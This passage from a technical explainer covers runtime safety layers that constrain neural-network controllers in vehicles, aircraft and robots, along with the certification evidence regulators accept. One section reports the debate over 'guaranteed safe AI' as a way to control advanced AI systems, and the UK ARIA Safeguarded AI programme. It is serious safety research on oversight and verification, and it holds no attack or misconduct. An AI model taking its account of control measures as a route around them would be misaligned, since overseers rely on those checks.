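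The speed limit calculation allows 0.01 s for computing, but in the tests the layer's two programs took up to 0.038 s and 0.010 s. Allowing for both lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. The difference hardly matters here, but the proved limit was too high because it relied on an optimistic computing time that no proof had checked.

The layer also does less than the braking layer, because it guards only against missed obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road and Apollo has not detected it, the layer brakes. Once Apollo has detected the deer, the layer releases the brakes, even if Apollo then hits it. Bansal and colleagues argue that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and that their layer cannot determine which is worse.

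### Letting the layer use the network's output

A safety layer that detects only that something is nearby will also brake for a car parked in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues reduce these false alarms by letting the layer use the lane markings that the neural network detects. The layer brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned components in this way.

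The original guarantee provably still holds if the safety layer uses only functions that are independent of the one it guards, meaning that neither uses the other's output. The original layer guaranteed safety when only obstacle detection failed. Lane detection is correct under that assumption, so the layer can use it without weakening the guarantee. The layer may not use anything that obstacle detection relies on, such as a program that prepares the camera images, because one fault could then make both fail.

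The new safety layer gives the same guarantee as the original, but it protects less well in cases the guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose the network misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane at the same time. Suppose also that the lane error alone would cause a failure with probability 0.1, that the missed obstacle alone would cause one with probability 0.8, and that the wrong lane misleads the new layer with probability 0.5. By Bansal and colleagues' formulas, the system then fails with probability 0.82 without a safety layer, 0.10 with the original layer and 0.46 with the new one. They call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on how often the two errors coincide. In their test system, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so low sun might well cause both errors.

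In a simulated test with an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone and in none with either version of the layer. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never crashed in any of the three setups, but it finished its route in only one run out of ten with the original layer, compared with seven with the new one.

Bansal and colleagues also tried sending information the other way, from the layer to a route planner. The planner received the missed obstacle's location and steered round it in time to finish 29 of 39 runs. The team tested this in a different simulator, so nobody has yet shown both directions working together.

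Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence by themselves, since they are consistent with a crash rate as high as 26 per cent. The argument for the layer relies instead on the geometry of the laser beams. It assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover crossing traffic or pedestrians who step into the road.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

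The braking layer depends on a model of the vehicle, a statement of what must not happen, and a proof that connects the two. Some researchers want to control far more capable AI systems in the same way. In the subtitle of *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of designs with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

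Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a formal proof applies to the model, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal errors. These checks did not cover the parachute or the terrain. An analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so most of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

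Dickson thinks most of the harms people fear from AI are much harder to model than a landing. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot produce dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that a computer would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely what a new virus would do. In 2022, one of the most advanced biological simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the body's initial state that nobody can collect.

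Nora Ammann, who works with Dalrymple, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be vague as long as everything it states is true. For example, the stopping proof needs only the statement "the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s²", which stays true if a road allows stronger braking. Ammann would treat viruses similarly. A program would check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Entry involves only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, so the program would not have to simulate a body. The machine would reject every sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter, including some useful gene therapies.

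This answers the demand for complete simulations well, but a statement vague enough to be certain to be true may be useless. For example, the braking rule might assume a deceleration of only 1 m/s² to allow for black ice. The vehicle would then need 208 m of clear road at 20 m/s and could hardly drive at that speed in a town. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and declined to be a co-author, doubts that models can be both true and useful for the harms that matter. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what the biological proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls the whole approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

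Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system in operation, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because a monitor can check the assumptions the guarantee depends on.

Dickson takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can instead limit the probability of harm. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves out misinformation, one of Dickson's main examples. Braking is one of the easier cases because the mechanics are well known and only a few quantities are uncertain.

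Dickson also points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a physical machine is the one the proof describes, the same problem that buyers of OpenTitan chips have. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that the buyer must then trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds's demonstration might have come from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK research funding agency ARIA. Dalrymple launched it in 2024, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was for AI systems to manage physical operations under quantitative safety guarantees.

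In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this went to software tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. First-round projects are continuing, including one whose team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it.

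ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending against cyberattacks, not to any failure to model the physical world. The changes are therefore not a concession to Dickson, but they do postpone a test of his main objection. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which is software running on a digital machine whose behaviour engineers can model almost exactly. Dickson never disputed that proofs work well for such software, and he expected AI to make them easier.

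Physical systems remain a later goal. The programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), describes a possible application that is in effect a Simplex architecture with all its parts certified together. It also calls for tools that check whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to open another funding round for applications before then.

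## What still holds when the system changes after deployment?

Suppose the delivery company retrains its vehicles' neural network every month on recordings from the road. The brake pads wear, the braking layer adjusts its rule based on its measurements, and the manufacturer sends out new firmware. Each change affects a different part of the safety argument.

| Change | What still holds | What engineers have to check again |
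|---|---|---|
| New weights in the main controller | The layer's full guarantee | That the controller's authority, timing and interfaces are the same as before |
| Wear, load or weather | The proof about the firmware | Physical assumptions, such as the braking force |
| A layer that learns | Only what someone has proved for everything it could learn | How wrong the learned part can be |
| New firmware or limits in the layer | Proofs about parts that don't depend on the change | The changed code, the new limits and the installation |

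### Retraining the main controller

The company can retrain the network without redoing the safety argument, because the argument never mentions the network. Let R be the set of recoverable states and F(x, u) the state one period after the vehicle carries out command u in state x. The layer's output L(x, u) is the network's command u if that keeps the vehicle safe and recoverable, and the backup's command otherwise. Therefore

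for every x in R and every u, F(x, L(x, u)) is in R.

The statement holds for every command u, whether it comes from last month's network, this month's network or a random number generator. Because it applies to each command separately, it would still hold if the company changed the weights between checks.

This independence matters most where the main controller is hardest to model. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, point out that robots often perform best near the limits of tyre grip or balance, where models of their motion are least reliable. They therefore certify only a recovery mode and make no assumptions about how the main controller behaves. Around the path that the recovery mode follows, they calculate a "tube" of states from which it is certain to return to that path. If the switch happens at time τ inside the tube, the distance from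 the path at any later time t is at most

e^(−γ(t−τ)) × (distance at the switch),

where γ is the certified rate of recovery. With γ = 1 per second, the bound halves every 0.7 seconds. The team tested the method on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, and it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive racing line. The recovery mode still needs a model that is good enough for a wet track, but the racing controller does not.

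*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) takes the same approach with a plant model learned from data. It calls its safety proof "policy-agnostic" because the proof relies only on the backup controller and an analysis of the model's uncertainty.

The guarantee depends on a few things that a software update can change by accident. One is the acceleration available to the controller. If the update also unlocks more motor power, so that the vehicle can accelerate at 5 m/s² instead of 3, the worst-case monitor needs 37.0 m at 20 m/s instead of 36.4 m. Timing has a larger effect. If the new network is bigger and shares a processor with the layer, so that the layer runs every 0.2 seconds instead of every 0.1, the required distance rises to 39.4 m. A monitor that still uses 36.4 m could then let the vehicle hit the obstacle at about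 6 m/s.

Interfaces can change too. Suppose the new network and the motor's software both express acceleration as a fraction of full power, while the layer still reads it in m/s². A command of 0.5 then produces 1.5 m/s², but the layer calculates with 0.5 m/s². Engineers can test for all of these changes without examining the network's weights.

A safety layer that works well can hide a network that is getting worse. The parcels may still arrive even if the old network triggered the brakes once a week and the new one triggers them ten times a day. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends recording the commands the controller proposed separately from those the machine carried out. Otherwise, engineers may conclude from the successful deliveries that the network is safe by itself, and later remove the layer or train the next network on misleading data.

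### Giving an adapting controller time to recover

A constraint layer can prevent an adaptive controller from adapting. If a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, the controller can detect this only by using the actuator and measuring a turn in the wrong direction, which may briefly take the spacecraft outside its normal range. If the constraint layer latches, it switches to a safe mode at the first breach and stays there, so the controller cannot correct for the fault.

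Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found in simulation that a latching shield could suppress even a capable adaptive controller. The controller was a neural network that inferred actuator faults from the spacecraft's motion. For faults within the range covered in training, it recovered from 97.8 per cent of actuator reversals and 94.4 per cent of changes in actuator strength. A conventional controller that didn't allow for faults recovered from none.

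Shojaei's solution is to give the controller a deadline. The layer lets it work on the problem and calls the backup only if it has not recovered in time. The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors or delays into a limit with a chosen coverage, meaning the probability that the next one falls within it. Engineers first run n recoveries that they did not use for training, and sort them by duration. For a permitted error rate α, the deadline is the recovery time in position

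(n + 1)(1 − α),

rounded up to a whole number. With 99 runs and 95 per cent coverage, this is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the deadline is the 95th shortest recovery time.

The reasoning requires no assumption about how recovery times are distributed. If the next recovery comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are ranked from shortest to longest. In 95 of those places, it is no longer than the 95th shortest calibration run. If that run took 40 seconds, the layer waits 40 seconds before it intervenes. On average, it then interrupts no more than 5 per cent of all recoveries, and those would have succeeded later or not at all. The other 95 per cent finish within the wait, but this figure is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set of 99 runs could easily give 92 or 97 per cent.

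The method counts runs that never recover as infinitely long, so it gives a finite deadline only if at most four of the 99 runs fail. At a recovery rate of 94.4 per cent, one would expect five or six failures, so engineers would probably have to accept lower coverage for that type of fault. In Shojaei's tests, the deadline kept the controller 94.5 per cent autonomous and still caught cases where it did not recover.

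A deadline does not limit the damage that the controller can do before time runs out. A spacecraft far from anything else can often turn the wrong way for 40 seconds without harm, but a vehicle heading for a wall could hit it in that time. Engineers therefore need two boundaries. The controller may take the plant past the inner one until the deadline, but the layer must intervene before the plant crosses the outer one, beyond which the backup can no longer save it.

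The coverage also lapses if the controller carries what it learns from one run to the next, because the old calibration runs then came from a different controller. A controller may adapt during a run, as Shojaei's does, as long as it starts each run with the same weights and the same method of adapting. Suppose the original recovery times were spread evenly between 0 and 100 seconds, giving a deadline of about 95 seconds. If retraining made every recovery take 20 per cent longer, only 79 per cent would meet that deadline.

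Recalibrating solves this for a single update, but sometimes the recalibration itself leads to another change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. In its example, a robot keeps a calibrated distance from pedestrians. When the robot changes its route, the pedestrians react differently, so the distance is no longer right. Correcting the distance changes the route again.

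### Adaptive control when the plant drifts

Changes in the plant, such as worn brake pads, are more serious for the constraint layer than changes in the network, because they can weaken the backup.

Adaptive control is the traditional way to deal with such drift. The controller compares the plant's actual behaviour with its expected behaviour and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. For example, if the vehicle's motor has lost a fifth of its force, a command for 1 m/s² produces only 0.8. The controller gradually raises the command to 1.25, which produces the intended 1 m/s².

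Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, apply this method to one layer of a neural network that compensates for weakened actuators. They choose the layer before deployment by disturbing each layer's weights in simulation and measuring how this affects the tracking error, which is the difference between the plant's actual and intended states. In operation, the chosen weights W change at the rate

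Γδzᵀ − γW.

Here z is the layer's input, δ is the tracking error traced back through the network to this layer, and Γ and γ are positive constants. The first term moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and the second pulls them towards zero so they cannot grow without limit.

Taheri and colleagues proved that the tracking error shrinks to within a fixed bound and stays there. They assume that every actuator keeps some of its force, that disturbances are limited and act in directions the actuators can counter, and that some fixed set of weights would nearly compensate for the fault. A reversed actuator breaks the first assumption. The size of the bound depends on the weakest actuator and the largest disturbance, which are both unknown, so the theorem does not guarantee that the vehicle will stay, for example, a metre away from a wall.

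The X-15 rocket plane showed that adaptive control can be dangerous outside the conditions in which it works. Small movements of the plane's tail surfaces had a large effect in the lower atmosphere but almost none near the edge of space. The third X-15 carried Honeywell's MH-96, an early adaptive flight controller that adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly it corrected a given error. The MH-96 raised the gain until it detected a small, rapid oscillation, a sign that the gain was nearly too high, and then lowered it. The aircraft made more than 60 flights with this system.

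On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the aircraft's controls. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the aircraft drift off its heading, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a steep dive, and Adams had a good chance of pulling out. But the aircraft then began to pitch up and down, which prevented the MH-96 from reducing its gain as the air became thicker. The pitching grew more violent until the forces exceeded 15 g and the aircraft broke up at around 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

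The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, so the MH-96 adaptive controller did not start the emergency. But a failure of adaptation caused the final break-up. The MH-96 relied on detecting a particular oscillation to reduce its gain, and after the spin that signal no longer worked as intended. More than 60 flights had not revealed the problem because none had included a recovery from a hypersonic spin.

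NASA gave an adaptive neural network less freedom on a modified F-15 in the 2000s. The network added corrections to another controller's commands, software limited the size of those corrections, and the pilot could return to the aircraft's conventional controls. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report a test in which engineers simulated a jammed tail surface by holding it still in flight. With the network on, pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft showed a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's reactions reinforce each other.

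The limits and the conventional controls made it reasonable to test a network that might perform badly. They would have offered less protection in a real emergency, because the engineers could cancel the simulated failure but a pilot cannot free a tail surface that has really jammed. Similarly, if the delivery vehicle's brakes are worn, switching from an adaptive network to a backup that relies on those brakes may not prevent a collision.

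*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) similarly leaves a trained controller unchanged and adds a correction, with the same size limit for any fault. A correction that stays large for a long time also suggests that the plant has changed permanently and that engineers should inspect it. The paper does not prove that the robot will recover, and describes such a proof as impractical for walking robots with unknown faults.

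### A constraint layer that learns

The constraint layer can also adapt, which would spare the vehicle from always driving as though the road were wet and steep. An adaptive barrier function adds a learned estimate of the disturbance to the condition that limits the controller's commands. Suppose a slope or a tailwind adds an unknown acceleration w to the vehicle. If the layer estimates w as ŵ, with an error of at most D, the earlier limit on the network's command becomes

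u ≤ b(kh/v − 1) − ŵ − D.

The designer must now define the barrier h for weaker brakes than the vehicle has, so that some braking force is left to counter the disturbance. If the brakes deliver 6 m/s², the designer might set b to 5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 60 m from an obstacle, h is 20 m, and with k = 1 per second the first term is zero.

Before it learns anything, the layer might use ŵ = 0 and D = 1, which requires the vehicle to slow at 1 m/s². On a 5 per cent downhill slope, w is about 0.5. Once the layer has learned this to within 0.1, it requires only 0.6 m/s². Moving from a level road onto the slope is dangerous if the layer still uses ŵ = 0 and D = 0.1, because it then requires only 0.1 m/s² where 0.5 m/s² is necessary.

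The margin D is therefore essential. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) compares controllers that must return a system to the safe set from outside it. An adaptive controller with a margin did so in 0.53 seconds, within the proved limit of 2.32 seconds, and kept the system there. Another without a margin brought the system into the safe set after 0.71 seconds, but the system then left again.

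Two series of flights with a 38-gram quadcopter show how much difference the margin makes. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025), the aircraft had to stay at least one metre from a central point, but its planned route was a circle with a radius of only 0.8 m, so the constraint layer had to intervene constantly. A fan blew air across part of the circle at 18 km/h. The layer learned the effect of the wind with a small neural network trained on the last ten seconds of flight, but it had no margin for the network's errors.

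Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) added such a margin in *Neural Barriers*. The quadcopter flew a figure of eight near two obstacles in a 27 km/h wind. A version of conformal prediction calculated D ten times a second by comparing the network's recent predictions with the aircraft's measured motion. The target coverage was 90 per cent. The table gives the share of time the aircraft was too close. The 2025 figures are for the parts of the circle where the wind had a significant effect, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

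| Constraint layer | 2025 flights | 2026 flights |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, no wind | 0% | 0% |
| No learning, in wind | 31.1% | 0.06%, with a worst-case margin |
| Older adaptive barriers | 45–47% | 53% |
| Network that learned in flight | 35.3% | 0.38–1.43% |
| Network trained beforehand | 15.9% | 0.41–1.38% |

In a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, a safety layer that learned in flight let the aircraft violate the safety constraint for longer than a fixed layer did. Its worst violations were also deeper, reaching about 67 cm from the central point, compared with 81 cm for the fixed layer. Pan and colleagues attribute this to "learning delay". The layer has to keep using an old model while a new one trains, and its first models are poor because they have seen little data. Later in the flight, the learning layer held the aircraft closer to the boundary than the fixed one did. This is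 useful on a long flight over open ground, but not where the first violation would cause a crash.

The 2026 flights were much safer. The network with the lowest violation rate trained its first model after collecting about 20 seconds of data, and its worst violations were typically half a centimetre deep. Another started training after about four seconds and typically let the aircraft go 12 cm too close. The layer that didn't learn was safer than both, but it kept the aircraft 27 cm from the edge of the forbidden area on average, compared with 16 to 18 cm for the learning layers. Learning therefore allowed a closer path but led to a few more violations. These are averages of only five flights, so the small differences between versions may be due to chance.

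Pan and colleagues say their method guarantees safety with a chosen probability. Their theorem about the error requires known limits on how fast the disturbance and the aircraft's motion can change. In the flights, they used a simpler estimate of the error that the theorem does not cover. The estimate it does cover was far more conservative. In one simulation, it kept the robot an average of 1.10 m from an obstacle, compared with 0.16 m for the simpler estimate and 1.61 m for a layer without learning.

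The conformal method also gives recent errors more weight than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), who developed the weighted method, showed that its coverage can still fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the data have changed. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, coverage started below the target and took about ten seconds to reach it.

Adaptive conformal inference accepts that conditions will change and corrects its margin after each mistake. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, explain the standard rule. If α is the target error rate and αₖ is the rate the layer uses at step k, then

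αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ),

where eₖ is 1 if the last prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 if not. A smaller αₖ gives a larger margin. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, every miss lowers αₖ by 0.009 and every success raises it by 0.001. The value can remain steady only if there are nine successes for each miss, so the long-run rate of misses is 10 per cent even if conditions change. If a safe command is always available, the constraint breaks only after a miss, so violations are no more frequent than that.

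This bound limits how often violations occur. With these settings, it allows up to 1,010 violations in 10,000 steps, and they can be consecutive. Starting from α₀ = 0.1, the layer uses its largest margin only after 12 consecutive misses. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s and checking ten times a second travels 24 m in that time.

The rule also treats minor and severe violations alike. Wu and colleagues correct this by replacing eₖ with eₖ(1 + βcₖ), where cₖ measures the severity of a violation from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity matters. This limits the long-run average severity to α/β and the frequency of violations to α. On a simulated car-on-a-hill problem with a target of 10 per cent, the standard rule led to violations in 6.0 per cent of steps and the new rule in 1.5 per cent. The test was demanding because the task rewarded the controller for breaking the constraint.

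*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combines adaptive conformal inference with learned safety filters. Such methods suit constraints that a machine can occasionally break without much harm, such as a comfort limit on acceleration. To prevent collisions, engineers would still need a fixed rule to back up the adaptive one.

A proof about a learning layer may not cover numerical problems in the layer's calculations. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) reports no divergence in 80 runs with heavier loads than usual, but a temporary instability with no load. The formula for the layer's correction divides by a quantity that can be very close to zero, so the correction can become enormous, which the formal analysis did not capture. An engineer could cap the correction, but would then have to prove that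 the capped correction is still enough.

A safer way to learn is to start with several models of the plant and eliminate those that the measurements contradict. Fulton and Platzer developed such a method in 2019, which also revises the control rules and their proofs to match the models. For the vehicle, the models might describe dry, wet and icy roads. The layer permits only commands that are safe under every model it has not ruled out. If the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², the layer can discard the icy model and allow higher speeds.

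*Who Improves the Robot?* points out that this is safe as long as an accurate model remains on the list. It would fail on an oil spill that none of the models describes. Weather also makes this harder, because the layer must restore the wet-road model when rain might have begun. Learning is simplest to justify when it can only make a proved rule stricter. If the layer learns to brake earlier than the fixed rule requires, a mistake causes delay but does not reduce safety.

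### Updating the layer itself

When the braking layer's firmware changes, the engineers have to rerun the proof on the new code and repair any steps that fail. The amount of work depends less on how many lines they changed than on how many other parts rely on those lines.

The seL4 developers' 2009 account of the kernel's verification describes two changes that required very different amounts of proof work. One added a system call that combined a few existing ones. It took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. The other changed how programs reply to messages and affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort, because the new mechanism interacted with so many other parts of the kernel.

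Engineers can reduce this work by dividing the firmware into parts with separate contracts, which allows incremental re-verification. Suppose one function of the braking layer calculates the required distance and another decides whether to brake. The proof of the second function assumes only that the first never returns too small a distance. If a programmer rewrites the calculation to run faster, the engineers must prove that the new function still meets this contract, but the proof of the decision remains valid. If the contract changes, they have to check everything that relies on it.

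A similar method works for proofs about neural networks. When a verifier has proved a property by splitting it into cases, it can often reuse the same splits after a small change to the weights. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports that this made verification of modified ACAS Xu networks 3.8 times faster on average. The verifier still rechecks every case, so the new proof is as trustworthy as the old one.

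Some updates change only a limit, such as the assumed deceleration of the brakes. Engineers can prepare for these by proving the firmware correct for every value in a range, say 3 to 6 m/s². A new value in that range then needs no new proof about the code, but it does need evidence from brake tests.

The vehicle can also check the proof. *Planning to Stop* (2026) cites proof-carrying code as a way to make such evidence independently checkable. In this approach, the manufacturer sends a proof with each program, and a small checker on the vehicle blocks installation if the proof is invalid. Unlike a digital signature, the proof shows that the code meets the specification stored on the vehicle. An update that changes the specification still needs human review.

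Even with a proof, manufacturers usually install an update on a few machines first. They can begin by running the new layer in the background while the old one stays in control, and investigate every disagreement between the two. This is safe, but it can't show what would have happened if the new layer's decisions had been carried out. Next, they let the new layer control a small group of vehicles.

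Such trials are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 50 vehicles drive for 200 hours each without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 hours. In a fleet of 5,000 vehicles, that could still mean 1.5 failures an hour. A summer trial also provides little evidence about driving on ice. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends testing an updated system in both its old and current operating conditions, directly after the update and again later, because a good final average can hide early failures.

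Risks also add up over repeated updates. If δₖ is the largest probability of a safety violation in round k, the probability of at least one violation in K rounds is no more than

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K.

If a system is updated monthly and the risk in each month is at most 0.1 per cent, adding the monthly limits gives a bound of 6 per cent on the total risk over five years. This holds even if the risks are not independent, but each limit must be valid for the version of the system in use that month. Engineers who use the same tests to choose every update also need some new tests, because they will gradually select versions that happen to do well on the old ones.

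If an update is faulty, the manufacturer may be able to restore the previous version, as airlines did with the A320's flight-control software. The vehicle needs room to store both versions and should switch between them only when it is stationary with the brakes on. Secure boot normally rejects old firmware, so the manufacturer must either wait to raise the minimum accepted version until the new firmware has proved reliable, or sign the old code again under a new version number.

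Rolling back a software update can restore physical limits that the system no longer meets. Suppose an update lowers the assumed deceleration from 6 to 5 m/s² because the brake pads have worn, but also introduces an unrelated fault. If the manufacturer returns to the previous version, the safety layer will again use 6 m/s². In the worst case, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s would then hit an obstacle at about 8 m/s. Engineers can avoid this by storing the physical limits separately from the program, so that they can roll back the code without losing the latest brake measurements.

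## What evidence do certifiers and regulators accept?

Aviation regulators require any system failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, this means an average of no more than about one per billion (10⁹) flight hours for each such failure. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators did not want new designs to be any worse, so they took this rate as the limit for all system failures combined. They assumed that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways, and divided the limit equally among them.

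### Why testing cannot confirm the target

At a constant failure rate of λ per hour, a system has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without a failure. This probability falls below 5 per cent when λt exceeds about 3, so after t hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that

λ ≤ 3/t.

To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, a company needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 5,000 delivery vehicles that each drive eight hours a day would need 205 years. If the company retrains the neural network every month, each version collects only about 1.2 million hours, enough to show a failure rate below 2.5 per million hours at best.

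Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the same limit in 1993 by asking how well a good record predicts the future. If all failure rates seem equally likely at first, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t/(t + s).

A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

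Measuring how quickly debugging improves a program and extrapolating the trend still leaves an impractical amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth, and in the fitted trend each correction reduced the failure rate about fourfold. Even if that continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running time.

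Testing can work for a program that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach the same target in 16 days for a program that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second. They set such cases aside because flight controls process at least ten inputs a second and usually need most of the computer's capacity.

The braking layer also runs ten times a second, but its calculation is tiny. If each check takes a microsecond and does not depend on earlier ones, 100 processor cores could run the checks for three billion hours of driving in less than two weeks. The testers would still need test cases in which distances and speeds occur as often as they do on real roads, and a reliable way to tell whether each answer was right. A proof is probably easier for such a small program.

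All these figures assume that the software stays the same. A small change can introduce a new fault, so hours of operation with the old version count only if engineers can argue that the change doesn't invalidate them, and that argument depends on understanding the code, not on statistics. The Airbus A320's flight-control computers had a long service record before version L104. Daniels is surprised that the sudden dive came so soon after that update, because regulators had long published guidance on protecting aircraft from flipped bits.

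### Separate rules for random faults and design errors

Safety standards treat random hardware faults and design errors differently. Engineers calculate how often the hardware will fail. Design errors have no comparable failure statistics, so the standards prescribe development methods that become stricter as the possible harm increases.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. Engineers use the failure rates of the hardware's components, including the share of failures that redundant copies have in common, to calculate whether it meets the limit. For software, the standard lists techniques and how strongly it recommends each at each level. The 2010 edition "highly recommends" formal proof only at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and above, it also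 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

A SIL 4 label on software therefore means that the developers used methods considered suitable for SIL 4. Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in 100 million hours or shown that these methods produce it. The standard also describes how a long service record can support a claim, using the same arithmetic as above. For SIL 3, which allows one failure in ten million hours, the software needs 30 million hours without a failure. It must not have changed during that time, and its earlier use must have been similar to the new application.

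ISO 26262 applies the same division to road vehicles. At its highest level, ASIL D, the average rate at which random hardware faults violate a safety goal must be below one in 100 million hours. The standard sets no such limit for software. Triplicating the braking layer's processor can help the delivery vehicle's manufacturer meet the hardware limit, but it doesn't count as evidence for the program, and a proof of the program doesn't help meet the hardware limit.

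In aviation, the worst effect of a failure determines both the permitted failure rate and the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must work.

| Worst effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
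| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |

### Credit for proofs and runtime monitors

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must justify that the proof method is sound, meaning it never accepts a false statement, and state and justify all its assumptions. If they rely on a tool's result without checking it, they must also show that the tool is fit for the purpose.

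A proof that the braking program never miscalculates the stopping distance could replace tests at thousands of speeds. The engineers would still have to test the program on the actual processor, because the proof relies on a model of that processor. They would also need another way to show that the program contains no unintended functions, since structural coverage reveals these only through tests.

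In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European regulator EASA (2026) argues that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that principle, a language model could write the proof about the braking program as long as a trusted checker verified it.

The industry standard ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft. It describes a form of the Simplex architecture that can have more than one backup. Developers concentrate their evidence on the parts that keep the aircraft safe. Slagel and colleagues mention that NASA has also published guidance, Brat and Pai's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023). Brat and Pai call their recommendations preliminary. Following such a document gives an applicant a recognised method, but the aviation authority still decides whether the evidence is good enough for a particular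 aircraft.

### A safety argument for a neural-network controller

The US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, assume that engineers can verify a controller directly. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined how a neural network could meet them with a constraint layer that uses control barrier functions. They summarise the usual reasoning as

C ∧ V ∴ P,

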